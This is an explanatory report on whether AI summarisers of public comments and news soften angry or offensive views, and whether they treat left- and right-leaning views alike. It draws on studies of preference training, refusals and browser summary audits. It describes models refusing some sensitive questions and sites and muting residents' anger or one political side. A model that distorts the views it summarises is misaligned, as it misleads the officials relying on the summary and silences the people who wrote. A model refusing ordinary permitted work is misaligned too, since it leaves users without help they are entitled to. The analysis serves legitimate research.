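The models summarised each comment separately, so they never had to fit the street vendor's views and those of thousands of other people into six sentences. A 1% difference hardly matters in the summary of a single letter. It could matter more in a tool that ranks comments and includes only the best, where a slight disadvantage might exclude a comment.

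## How much of the softening comes from safety training

Safety training is the obvious explanation when a model turns "Stop bringing in people whose religion treats women as property" into "concerns about cultural integration", but the summary's length or the council's own instructions could also be the cause. The fix depends on which it is. The council can ask for longer summaries or rewrite its instructions, but a habit that the model acquired in training is harder to change, and the council may need a different model.

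### Five possible causes

Safety training causes softening if a copy of the same model, trained in the same way but without the safety examples, would soften offensive views less. Four other causes could produce the same vague sentence in a summary.

| Possible cause | How it would soften a view | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The model has learned to avoid wording that resembles hate or abuse. | Offensive views lose more than equally angry views on dull subjects, and lose less in a copy trained without safety examples. |
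| Compression | A few words cannot hold every claim, reason and feeling. | Views on all subjects lose force, longer summaries lose less, and people with the same word limit do much the same. |
| Habits learned before post-training | The reports and minutes that the model learned from already describe anger as "concern". | A base model softens too. |
| A general preference for calm, professional prose | People who judge answers during training like a composed tone. | Softening starts in post-training and affects all subjects. |
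| The operator's instructions | The request asks for neutrality, balance or "the important parts". | Softening changes when the request changes, although the model stays the same. |

Several of these causes can operate at once, and some findings favour causes other than safety training. PNNL's example of a bad extract described future transmission lines as "a concern", though developers don't train models to be careful about that topic. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay, the model removed the disgust from a post about changing jobs. Grok's additions to posts about abortion became less one-sided when researchers deleted one instruction.

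A model without safety training would still soften some views, because the text it learned from has its own norms and omissions. An operator cannot remove the safety training to find out which views, because that training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. For both reasons, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) criticises the idea that post-training is a thin filter over a neutral core.

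The effect of safety training is hardest to separate from that of a model's preference for calm prose, because both come from post-training. If a finished model softens views more than its base model does, either could be responsible.

### How preference training can soften text by accident

A developer can produce a model that softens views without asking for one. Post-training usually begins with examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The model then writes pairs of answers to many requests, and people choose the better answer in each pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the mathematics of learning from these choices. They assume that each answer *y* to a request *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), called the reward. The probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference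 between the two rewards:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)])).

The developer then trains the model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the version it started as, called the reference model. The ideal result of this training is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y* to request *x*, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model does. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the trained model move further from the reference model. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 100%.

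Suppose the reference model has only two ways to summarise a batch of angry letters. It writes "Residents say the council lied and want the hostel closed" 60% of the time and "Residents raised concerns about the hostel" 40% of the time. If raters score the blunt sentence 1 point lower and β is 0.5, its weight becomes 0.6 × exp(−1/0.5) = 0.6 × 0.135 = 0.081. The mild sentence keeps its weight of 0.4. The blunt sentence's share therefore falls from 60% to 0.081/(0.081 + 0.4), or about 17%.

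With a gap of 1 point, the first formula implies that raters would still prefer the blunt sentence 27% of the time, but the trained model writes it less often than that. The next table shows how the blunt sentence's share, originally 60%, depends on β and on the raters' preference.

| Raters who prefer the mild sentence | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% (gap of 1 point) | 36% | 17% | Under 0.01% |
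| 52.5% (gap of 0.1 points) | 58% | 55% | 36% |

With a weak penalty, a preference too slight to detect easily in a small group of raters cuts the probability of the blunt sentence from 60% to 36%. Nobody in this example wanted to hide the residents' anger. Some raters may have found the blunt sentence offensive and others may just have found the mild one more pleasant to read, but the formula gives the same result for either reason.

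Real training only approximates this result, and a real model chooses among countless sentences. But training on preferences about tone does change a model's tone. Rafailov and colleagues tested their method on controlling the sentiment of a model's text, among other tasks.

Raters can also favour stock phrases even if they don't dislike bluntness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that they do so even when the answers are equally correct, and that collecting more preferences doesn't remove the bias.

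In the formula, such a bias makes common phrases more common. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of half the natural logarithm of an answer's probability under the reference model, and β is again 0.5. Training then squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. A stock phrase that starts at 90% ends at about 99%, and an unusual sentence that starts at 10% ends at about 1%. The bias would favour the blunt sentence in the earlier example, which started as the more likely of the two. In official summaries, though, "residents raised concerns" is surely the more familiar wording. Developers know about this narrowing, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several remedies, such as choosing training examples so that the model still gives rare but good answers.

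It is less certain that raters mark bluntness down. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human preferences for training models, includes raters' written reasons for their choices. Only 5.9% of these explanations mentioned style, while 90.1% mentioned helpfulness, correctness or similar qualities. The researchers had told the raters to concentrate on substance, and other developers may give different guidance. Raters may also like familiar phrases without noticing, and so not report it.

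Safety training can affect text that has nothing to do with safety. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) compares a model before and after safety training of several strengths. The model sometimes refused harmless requests, especially after strong training. To isolate changes that did not depend on content, the researchers gave both versions strings of random tokens and compared the probabilities of the first few tokens of their answers. They concluded that safety training introduces a general bias. Refusals start in those first tokens, so the result is little evidence about wording later in an answer. But if the bias extends to wording, safety training could soften complaints about bin collections as well as comments about immigrants, and comparing how much each is softened would underestimate its effect.

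### Four models label posts about a war

Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, asked whether models with stronger safety training are more likely to label other people's opinions as neutral. They had earlier collected more than 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine from the Chinese platform Weibo and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise the narratives in at most 20 words each and label them pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. This is close to what a consultation tool does. GPT-3.5 labelled most of the narratives neutral, but after checking with experts on the subject, Rogers and Zhang changed many of those labels to pro-Russian.

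The new study used the same posts and instructions with four open models: Meta's Llama 2, the French Mistral 7B, the Chinese Qwen 1.5 and Falcon 7B from the United Arab Emirates. An earlier experiment had ranked these models' guardrails, meaning their built-in safety measures, based mainly on how often they refused to complete phrases such as "why are older men". Llama had the strongest guardrails, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon.

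All four models labelled most posts neutral, and ranking them by how often they did so gave the same order as ranking them by the strength of their guardrails. Rogers and Zhang conclude that stronger bias mitigation goes with more neutral labelling. However, with only four models, two unrelated rankings would match one time in 24. The differences in labelling were also small, and Rogers and Zhang report no significance test.

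Falcon's results count against safety training as the main cause of the neutral labels. Falcon often completed the phrases with offensive stereotypes, yet it labelled nearly as many posts neutral as Llama did. If guardrails produced most of the neutral labels, Falcon's labels should have been much closer to the experts'. Something the four models had in common probably matters more.

One possible cause is the instruction, which defined a neutral narrative as one that gives factual updates and describes developments on the battlefield "without assigning blame". A post reporting that Hungary refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy fits that definition. The experts called it pro-Russian because they recognised it as part of a campaign against sanctions. Three of the four models called it neutral, arguably in line with the instruction.

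The models also misread posts. One post was about a Ukrainian captured by Russian forces after he insulted the mother of a dead Russian soldier. Llama wrongly summarised it as the Russians capturing the mother, and labelled the narrative neutral. Falcon summarised the events better but labelled the narrative pro-Ukrainian. These models were released no later than early 2024, and current models would probably make fewer such comprehension mistakes.

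Llama, the model with the strongest guardrails, sometimes gave the franker summary. GPT-3.5 described one narrative as "discussing the trust of Russian people in Putin" and labelled it neutral. Llama summarised the same narrative as claiming that 80% of Russians trusted Putin and that Russia had emerged stronger from the Wagner affair, and labelled it pro-Russian. For another post, Llama wrote that the United States used sanctions excessively and harmed ordinary people, while Qwen wrote that China opposed sanctions as ineffective.

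The four models differ in their developers, training text and knowledge of Chinese, so even a large difference between them could have had causes other than safety training. Refusals are also a rough measure of guardrails. When the researchers added a system prompt asking for safe answers, Llama refused more often, but Mistral and Qwen refused less often.

*Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) makes the stronger claim that developers' alignment work has made models worse at detecting obvious racial slurs when labelling text. The researchers present the claim as a deduction, and they speculate about the developers' motives. Confirming the claim would require comparing the same model before and after alignment training.

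### Answers that models hold back

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues made some comparisons of that kind, though for survey answers, in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They tested 26 models on 864 questions from surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 of the questions as sensitive because these covered subjects that developers commonly target in safety training, including domestic violence, religious tolerance and the acceptance of gay people.

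When a model refused a question, the researchers looked at the probabilities it had given to the possible answers at that moment. They kept only the valid options, rescaled their probabilities to 100% and calculated the average answer. They then compared it with the average in the survey:

score = 1 − |model's average − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option).

On the sensitive questions, the answers that the models suppressed scored 0.718 for closeness to the survey data, compared with 0.690 for the answers they gave freely. On a four-point scale, an error of one point gives a score of 0.67. The suppressed answers were closer to the survey data in 19 of the 23 models that had alignment training. Zahraei and colleagues call this an "alignment veto" because the model has an accurate answer that training stops it from stating.

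The gap of 0.028 is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. It also comes from comparing different questions. The models refused most often on questions about gay and transgender people, where they were fairly accurate when they did answer, and they answered questions about gender equality readily but inaccurately. Some of the gap may reflect which questions they refused. When the researchers used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the difference in average scores disappeared. They take this to mean that the veto covers only the narrow range of subjects that developers target.

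Their interventions are stronger evidence. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that controls refusal, and by adjusting it they could move the refusal rate from 0% to 100%. When they removed the direction, the model gave the answer its internal probabilities had indicated. In another test on one model, they copied internal activity from a question the model answered about one country to a question it refused about another. This reversed the refusal in 42 of 48 pairs, although the pairs covered only eight questions.

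The researchers also followed OLMo 32B, an open model whose developers publish a version from each stage of post-training. It refused 9% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning. This rose to 19% after direct preference optimisation (Rafailov et al.) and to 36% after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and then stayed there. Later training evidently made this model refuse more often without making its answers less accurate.

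A consultation tool is given the public's comments and doesn't rely on what the model learned about public opinion in training, so the study's most relevant finding is about how the questions were worded. Some asked the model to imagine being a person from a given country, and others asked how an average person there would respond. On sensitive questions, asking about an average person reduced refusals and made the answers more accurate. Summarising residents' comments also means reporting other people's opinions, so it may avoid some refusals in the same way.

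However, asking about an average person made the models worse at reproducing the range of opinion within a country. The distance between their answers and the human distribution rose from 0.435 to 0.451, where 0 means the two are identical. A summariser with the same tendency would report the majority view more frankly but underrepresent people who disagree with it. Base models gained almost nothing from the rewording. GPT-5 gave the most accurate answers on sensitive questions and refused them barely more often than harmless ones, so post-training doesn't have to produce the veto.

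### Anger in stories, stage by stage

Evidence about refusals doesn't explain milder wording. The most detailed comparison of tone across training stages comes from a study of fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off human stories at four points and asked versions of OLMo 32B to finish them. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a public website. A classifier labelled each sentence with its main emotion. The table gives the percentage of sentences by emotion for the *New Yorker* stories, with the human endings for comparison.

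| Main emotion | Human | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval, disgust) | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

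Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, removed most of the conflict, including most of the anger and disgust. DPO, which trains the model on preferences between two answers, then nearly halved the surprise and curiosity, and the final stage changed little. Because most of the anger and disgust disappeared before DPO, the preference formula can explain only a small part of that loss. Fine-tuning needn't have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that it can make a model's output either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. The loss may depend on the tone of the examples.

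As anger became rarer, fear became slightly more common than in the human stories. Describing furious residents as "concerned" in a consultation summary is a similar substitution, but a finding about short stories is only weak evidence that summaries do this.

The base model is an awkward baseline for this comparison because its stories had more than twice as much conflict as the human ones. Fine-tuning reduced the conflict to below the human level. The base model's sentences also averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 in the human text, and a longer sentence is more likely to contain an emotional word.

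The later versions differed from the base model in their prompts as well as their training. The base model received only the unfinished story, while the later versions were also told to continue it in the same style and voice. To test the effect of this instruction, Li and colleagues gave the base model a similar one. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 79.0% to 68.9%, compared with 36.5% after fine-tuning. The instruction alone therefore accounts for about a quarter of the drop.

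Which training stage matters most also depends on the text. For StoryStar, the combined share fell from 37.1% to 31.3% with fine-tuning and then to 18.0% with DPO. It also fell overall in three other model families, but for these the researchers compared only the base and finished models. On the *New Yorker* stories, the combined share fell from 55–68% to 33–39%.

Li and colleagues did not separate safety examples from the rest of the training data. They suggest that raters may reward conventional writing, or that the businesslike prose of the training examples may carry over into stories. Both explanations amount to a general preference for calm prose, which fits the results at least as well as safety training does. Most of these stories presumably contained nothing a developer would want a model to avoid.

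They also say that less variation is desirable in summaries because users want consistency. Less variation is desirable in a summary's format, but not in the intensity of the views it reports.

### The missing comparison

There is fairly good evidence that post-training causes refusals, but much weaker evidence that its safety component causes milder wording, because no published study appears to have compared base and post-trained models on summaries of people's opinions.

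A study comparing safety-trained models with their base models would be difficult to design. A base model only continues text, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out, so if it were given a list of residents' comments and asked for a summary, it might well write more comments. Researchers could first show it several sets of comments with summaries, but the tone of those summaries would influence the result.

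Recent base models may also have learned from text that other models wrote. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) included OpenAI's older davinci-002 partly for this reason, as a relatively clean example of a model before alignment. If a newer base model has picked up the calm tone of post-trained models, comparing it with its post-trained version would underestimate the effect of post-training.

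Developers' documentation rarely helps identify the cause. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares how base and finished models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences. The effect of post-training differed between model families, and the developers' descriptions were too general to show which training goal had produced it.

A better experiment would compare two copies of a model given the same post-training, except that one never saw the safety examples. Both would summarise furious comments about immigrants and equally furious comments about bin collections. Suppose the copy that saw them softened 50% of the comments about immigrants and 30% of those about bins, and the other copy softened 35% and 28%. Safety examples would then account for 15 of the 50 percentage points on immigration and 2 of the 30 on bins. The remaining 35 points on immigration would have other causes, such as compression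 or a general preference for calm prose.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be very different. Researchers could begin by comparing summaries from the published versions of OLMo to find the training stage at which softening appears. They would have to repeat the post-training without the safety examples to measure how much those examples contribute.

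## Whether left- and right-leaning views are softened equally

Comparing comments about immigrants with comments about bin collections would show whether a model softens one subject more than another, but not whether it softens both sides of the same subject equally. When a council plans a hostel for asylum seekers, some residents call the arrivals invaders and others call the plan's opponents fascists. If the summary tones down only one group's comments, an official who reads it will think that side is calmer than it is. A model can also skew the summary by refusing more comments from one side, but unequal softening can skew it even when the model accepts every comment.

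### How an impartial rule can cost one side more

Suppose readers rate the intensity of each comment from 0 to 10, and the model halves the distance between that rating and 4:

*new intensity* = 4 + (*old intensity* − 4) / 2.

The rule is the same for left- and right-leaning comments, but it lowers a furious comment by 2 points, from 8 to 6, and a firm one by only half a point, from 5 to 4.5.

Suppose 100 residents oppose the hostel and 100 support it. Seventy opponents write at 8 and thirty at 5, while twenty supporters write at 8 and eighty at 5. On average, opponents lose 1.55 points and supporters lose 0.8. Someone comparing these averages might accuse the model of favouring the hostel, although it softens a furious supporter exactly as much as a furious opponent. The effect is still unequal, and it can hurt either side. In a consultation about police violence, for example, the angrier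 comments might come from the left.

Unequal treatment means that the model softens equally harsh comments by different amounts because they take opposite sides. Suppose it takes 2 points from the opponents' furious comments but only 1 point from the supporters'. The supporters' average loss drops to 0.6, and the gap between the two sides grows from 0.75 to 0.95 points. But 0.75 points of that gap would exist even if the model treated both sides alike. A test for unequal treatment therefore has to compare equally harsh comments from each side, not just the averages.

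Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in the same news articles and compared the summaries. The summaries put less emphasis on Trump's presence than on Biden's, and presented Trump more as an individual than as part of the government. The programs they tested are now old, but the design isolates the effect of the name. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a judge model to compare an assistant's responses to the same type of prompt about a left-coded topic and a right-coded one, and to score the bias from 0 to 2. Topics are harder to match than names, since one topic may offer more to criticise.

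Under the halving rule, residents could avoid the loss by writing differently, and an opponent who writes at 5 loses no more than a supporter who does the same. That may not satisfy someone who is furious and wants the council to know it, but the rule applies equally to everyone. Under unequal treatment, residents on one side lose more because of what they believe, however they word it. In both cases, the official gets a wrong picture of how strongly each side feels.

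### Three browsers and 13,777 news articles

The most detailed comparison of the two sides comes from a study of news summaries. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, audited the summary features of Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet. They sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American outlets, five each on the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in each browser and requested the default summary. After removing failures, very short articles and pages with only video or audio, they had 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries.

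OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated the articles and the summaries on the same scales. It scored ideological bias from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), the stance towards each party as negative, neutral or positive, and anger and fear from 0 to 2. The researchers compared its ratings of 25 articles and their 75 summaries with a human annotator's. The ratings matched 80% of the time on ideological bias and on anger, 82% on the stance towards Republicans and 92% on the stance towards Democrats.

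The summaries softened anger most. Averaged across the browsers, 56.1% of the articles that expressed anger got a less angry summary, while 2.3% of the articles without anger got an angry one. GPT-5.2 detected strong anger in 791 articles but in only 37 of Edge's summaries. Neither left-leaning nor right-leaning outlets differed significantly from centrist ones in how often the summaries toned down their anger.

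Political slant was less evenly affected. The table gives the percentage of articles whose summary was more neutral than the article.

| Slant of the article | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 34% | 30% | 21% | 28.3% |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 53% | 28% | 19% | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33.3% |
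| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 22.6% |

Chrome and Comet toned down left-leaning and right-leaning articles about equally often, but Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. All three browsers toned down criticism of Republicans less often than praise of Republicans or criticism of Democrats. They also toned down praise of Republicans more often than praise of Democrats, but that difference was statistically significant only in Edge.

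A check for factual errors would not have revealed any of this, because a summary can present an argument as a neutral discussion and still get every fact right. The article supported 88.3% of the sentences in an average Edge summary, the best result of the three, and Edge was almost equally accurate for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

The audit probably leaves out some of the harshest writing on the right. Xia and colleagues also considered Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but dropped them because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. Comet's message referred to the user's or organisation's settings, so the cause may have been a list of blocked sites rather than the content of particular articles.

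### Whether the wording of the articles explains the gaps

Xia and colleagues suspected that the two sides express their views differently, so they read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. They noticed that praise for a party often consists of positive framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summary easily evens out. Criticism tends to have more substance, so it survives. They also noticed that articles hostile to Republicans are usually about little else, whereas hostility to Democrats is often a side theme in an article that favours Republicans. If so, the party gaps would come from how journalists write, which affects the two parties' coverage unequally when it is summarised.

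If praise is toned down more readily than criticism, this should hold for both parties. The raw rates for Democrats are close, at 34.9% for praise and 33.3% for criticism, but the difference is clearer in a regression that controls for topic, length and the outlet's leaning. In Chrome, the odds of toning down praise were about 1.6 times the odds of toning down criticism for Democrats, and about 3.7 times for Republicans. A general tendency to tone down praise would not by itself explain why the gap is so much larger for Republicans.

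The news being summarised may account for some of the difference. A guilty verdict against Trump is bad news for Republicans, so GPT-5.2 would probably rate even a neutrally worded summary of it as negative. After the same adjustments, articles about Trump's legal cases were the least likely of any topic to get a summary that was more neutral towards Republicans.

The idea about side themes is harder to support with the published numbers. Of the articles hostile to Democrats, 27% also favoured Republicans, while 14% of those hostile to Republicans also favoured Democrats. If summaries toned down criticism more often in these mixed articles than in the rest, at the same rates for both parties, those rates would have to be about 93% in mixed articles and 11% in the rest to produce the observed gap of 10.7 percentage points. No group of articles in the table has a rate near 93%. A more believable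 difference of 30 points between the rates would explain only about 4 of the 10.7 points. Side themes may still matter in articles that don't openly favour the other party, but the overlap is too small to explain the gap by itself.

Wording is an even weaker explanation for Edge's gap in ideological bias, because all three browsers summarised the same articles. If right-leaning articles used language that any summariser tends to lose, Chrome and Comet should have toned them down more often too. Edge also doesn't seem to soften everything more heavily and so affect wording that the others leave alone, because it toned down 34% of left-leaning articles, compared with Chrome's 30%. In the regression, Edge's odds of toning down an article were about 1.4 times Chrome's for left-leaning articles and about 7 times Chrome's for right-leaning ones.

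Differences in extremity don't explain most of the 19-point gap either. GPT-5.2 rated 199 articles as far right and only 15 as far left, so the right-leaning articles were harsher on average and gave Edge more to tone down. But even if Edge had toned down all 199, it would still have toned down about 49% of the moderately right-leaning articles, compared with about 34% of the left-leaning ones. The extreme articles could therefore account for roughly 4 of the 19 points.

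Edge may still be responding to something other than politics. It reduced anger in 73% of angry articles, compared with 53% for Chrome and 42% for Comet. If right-leaning journalists write more angrily, a strong rule against anger would soften their articles more, even without any political bias. The regression doesn't control for how angry each article is, so it can't rule this out. Comparing Edge's summaries of equally angry left- and right-leaning articles could settle the question, and the researchers have published the data needed to do this.

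A reading of 15 sets of summaries produced some evidence of unequal treatment. One article argued that it was misleading to blame Trump for a particular problem. Comet's summary included that argument, but Edge's first described the article as one that "discusses whether Trump is responsible" and then gave a milder version of the argument. Edge usually introduces its text as a clear, concise summary, but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. This is too rare to cause the whole gap, but it suggests that Edge sometimes handles the two kinds of article differently. The researchers think Edge may be biased in this way.

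Under the rating instructions, GPT-5.2 was to judge only the perspective of a text's author and ignore views that the author quotes or describes. A summary that begins "The article argues that immigration must stop" describes somebody else's view, so a rater following the instructions could call it neutral even though it is faithful. Some of what the audit counts as reduced bias may therefore be accurate attribution, which a consultation summary needs. This doesn't explain why Edge's figures differ so much between left and right, unless Edge also attributes right-leaning arguments more carefully than left-leaning ones.

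The way journalists write probably explains much of the difference between praise and criticism of Republicans, since that difference appears in all three browsers. It doesn't explain why Edge alone toned down right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones. The audit can't show whether Copilot's training, Microsoft's instructions or a safety policy is responsible. A council that wrote its own instructions might not see the same gap with Microsoft's model, or might create one with Google's model that Chrome doesn't have.

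The browsers' task resembles the first step of a consultation tool that summarises each letter separately. But the articles were written by professional journalists, who rarely use insults in their own voice, and editors remove some of the insults they do use. The audit is therefore better evidence of how models handle slanted arguments than of how they handle abuse.

### Immigration, gender and religion

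The overall figures don't show the large differences between topics. The next table again gives the percentage of slanted articles that got a more neutral summary, averaged over the browsers. The article counts include neutral articles, so the percentages are based on fewer articles than the table lists.

| Topic | All articles | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 528 | 16% | 36% |
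| Abortion | 188 | 29% | 36% |
| Gender and diversity | 310 | 19% | 25% |
| Economy | 1,408 | 32% | 29% |
| Religion | 350 | 30% | 26% |
| Guns | 162 | 36% | 28% |
| Israel and the Middle East | 1,234 | 45% | 33% |

On immigration, summaries toned down right-leaning articles more than twice as often as left-leaning ones. The gap averaged 20 points across the three browsers. If Chrome and Comet had treated the two sides equally, Edge's gap would have had to be 60 points. Chrome, Comet or both therefore probably also toned down right-leaning articles on immigration more often, although neither showed such a gap across all topics combined.

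Summaries could also add a slant to neutral articles. On immigration, 10% of neutral articles got a left-leaning summary and 2% got a right-leaning one. The figures were 14% and 3% on gender and diversity, and 10% and 4% on abortion. A consultation tool with the same tendency might make undecided residents seem to support the more liberal option. That would resemble the directional shifts Tsirtsis and colleagues saw in rewritten posts.

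The summaries softened left-leaning views more on guns and on Israel and the Middle East. Xia and colleagues point out that the direction of the shift often matches the party voters associate with an issue. Summaries shifted left on gender and abortion, traditionally Democratic issues, and right on guns and national security, traditionally Republican ones. Immigration, also traditionally a Republican issue, doesn't fit this pattern. With so few topics, the match could be a coincidence, but the reversals make it hard to argue that these browsers always soften conservative views more.

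Immigration also stands out for how the summaries changed fear. Among immigration articles that expressed no fear, 22% got a fearful summary, while 17% of the fearful ones got a less fearful summary. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that condensing an article removes the context that made a threat seem milder. On every topic, between 51% and 63% of angry articles got a less angry summary. Together, these changes could make angry residents look frightened, and a council might then reassure people who want it to change its policy.

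These results leave large gaps. The articles about religion are mainly about the Pope, Christian churches and atheism, so they show little about how models summarise criticism of Islam, which may be the most sensitive subject in a British or European consultation. The gender category mixes transgender rights with diversity programmes. The audit covered only English-language news from American outlets, so its results may not hold in other countries, languages or political systems.

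### Why earlier and later studies disagree

Several other studies have asked whether summaries favour one side, and their answers conflict. In 2024, the evidence pointed to a tilt against the right. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, gave nine models sets of 20 political tweets to summarise. In some sets each side had half the tweets, and in others one side had 75%. A classifier then labelled each sentence of the summary as left- or right-leaning. With only two sides, the study's measure of bias simplifies to

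*bias* = *left share of the tweets* − *left share of the summary*,

so a negative value means that the summary gave the left more space than its share of the tweets.

Most models' summaries showed fairly little tilt towards either side when the two sides had equal numbers of tweets. When the right had 75% of the tweets, its share of the summary fell to between 40% and 55% across models. When the left had 75%, its share was between 63% and 79%. Further training on summarising tweets often made the tilt worse. After the usual kind of training, BART Base cut the right's share from 75% of the tweets to 29% of the summary.

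Classifier errors explain only a small part of this. The classifier labelled about 92% of tweets correctly, so if its errors were equally likely in both directions, it would measure a true share of 75% as about 71%. It may have been less reliable on model-written sentences, especially if it learned to associate calm prose with the left. The summarisers were versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, which all predate modern safety training. They were weak by current standards, but their results show that a tilt to the left can arise without it.

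Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, used 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models wrote three summaries of each article: a default one, one aligned with Democratic views and one aligned with Republican views. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from each partisan version, and subtracted one accuracy from the other:

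*P* = accuracy(Democratic vs default) − accuracy(Republican vs default).

If a classifier recognised the Democratic versions 60% of the time and the Republican ones 63% of the time, *P* would be −3 points, meaning the default was harder to distinguish from the Democratic version. *P* averaged −2.8 points across all models and issues, −2.6 on immigration and −2.1 on LGBTQ+ rights. The largest gap was −9.5 points, for Google's PaLM 2 on guns. Vicuna-7B, one of the four models, showed almost no tilt on average.

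This measure doesn't compare a summary's slant with its article's. If the articles leaned Democratic, faithful summaries would too. The result also depends on how each model portrays a Republican. On immigration, words such as "security" and "fence" marked the Republican versions, while "advocate" and "reform" marked the Democratic ones. A model that exaggerated the Republican version would make its default summaries look Democratic, even if they were fair to both parties.

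Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, found hardly any left-right tilt. They asked four models to write neutral summaries of centrist reports on 1,018 political events, then measured how similar each summary was to left- and right-leaning reports on the same event. Most summaries were about equally similar to both. The largest difference between models was 0.005 on the similarity measure, with Gemini's summaries slightly closer to right-leaning reports than GPT's. But centrist reports contain little partisan content to soften, so the study mainly tested whether models add a slant.

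*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) found the opposite pattern. It tested 13 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on sets of articles about the same event, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. It treated a summary as fair if it was about a third left, a third centre and a third right. According to a classifier, the right's share was above a third for all 13 models, ranging from 37.5% to 65.6%, while the centre's was only 4.1% to 22.3%. The models also differed widely. The smallest Qwen model's summaries were 54% left-leaning, whereas the largest Gemma model's were 66% right-leaning.

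The expected third is based on ratings of the publishers, but the shares in the summaries come from a classifier applied to the text, and the two may disagree even on the original articles. If the classifier labels many articles from centrist publishers as left- or right-leaning, the centre will seem underrepresented even in a summary that copies those articles word for word. Scoring the original articles with the same classifier would show how much of the imbalance the models introduced.

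The table sets out what each study counted as balanced.

| Study | Input | What counts as balanced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | 20 tweets | The sides have the same shares in the summary as in the tweets | Right under-represented, mainly when it was the majority |
| Vijay and colleagues, 2024 | One news article | The default is equally easy to tell from either partisan version | Slightly closer to Democrats |
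| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | One centrist report | The summary is equally similar to reports from the left and the right | Nearly balanced |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Several articles from publishers across the spectrum | A third of the summary for each leaning | Right over-represented, centre under-represented |
| Xia and colleagues, 2026 | One news article | Articles on both sides become more neutral equally often | Balanced in two browsers, but not in Edge |

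These results can all be correct, because the studies measured different things. A summary that gave each side its exact share of the sentences but made one side's sentences much milder would pass the test with tweets and fail the one with browsers. The models also differ, from BART to the Gemini of 2026, and even models given the same articles can lean in opposite directions. There is no good basis for saying that language models in general favour the left or the right when they summarise, so an institution needs results for the model it uses.

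Models also do much of the labelling in these studies, and they too make political errors. Zhang and colleagues had their four models classify news articles as left, right or centre. On immigration and LGBT issues, GPT's errors more often placed articles too far to the right, while Gemini's more often placed them too far to the left. A study that used GPT as a judge could therefore find a different balance from one that used Gemini. This problem is less likely to explain the browser audit's results, because the same judge rated all three browsers and found a gap in only one.

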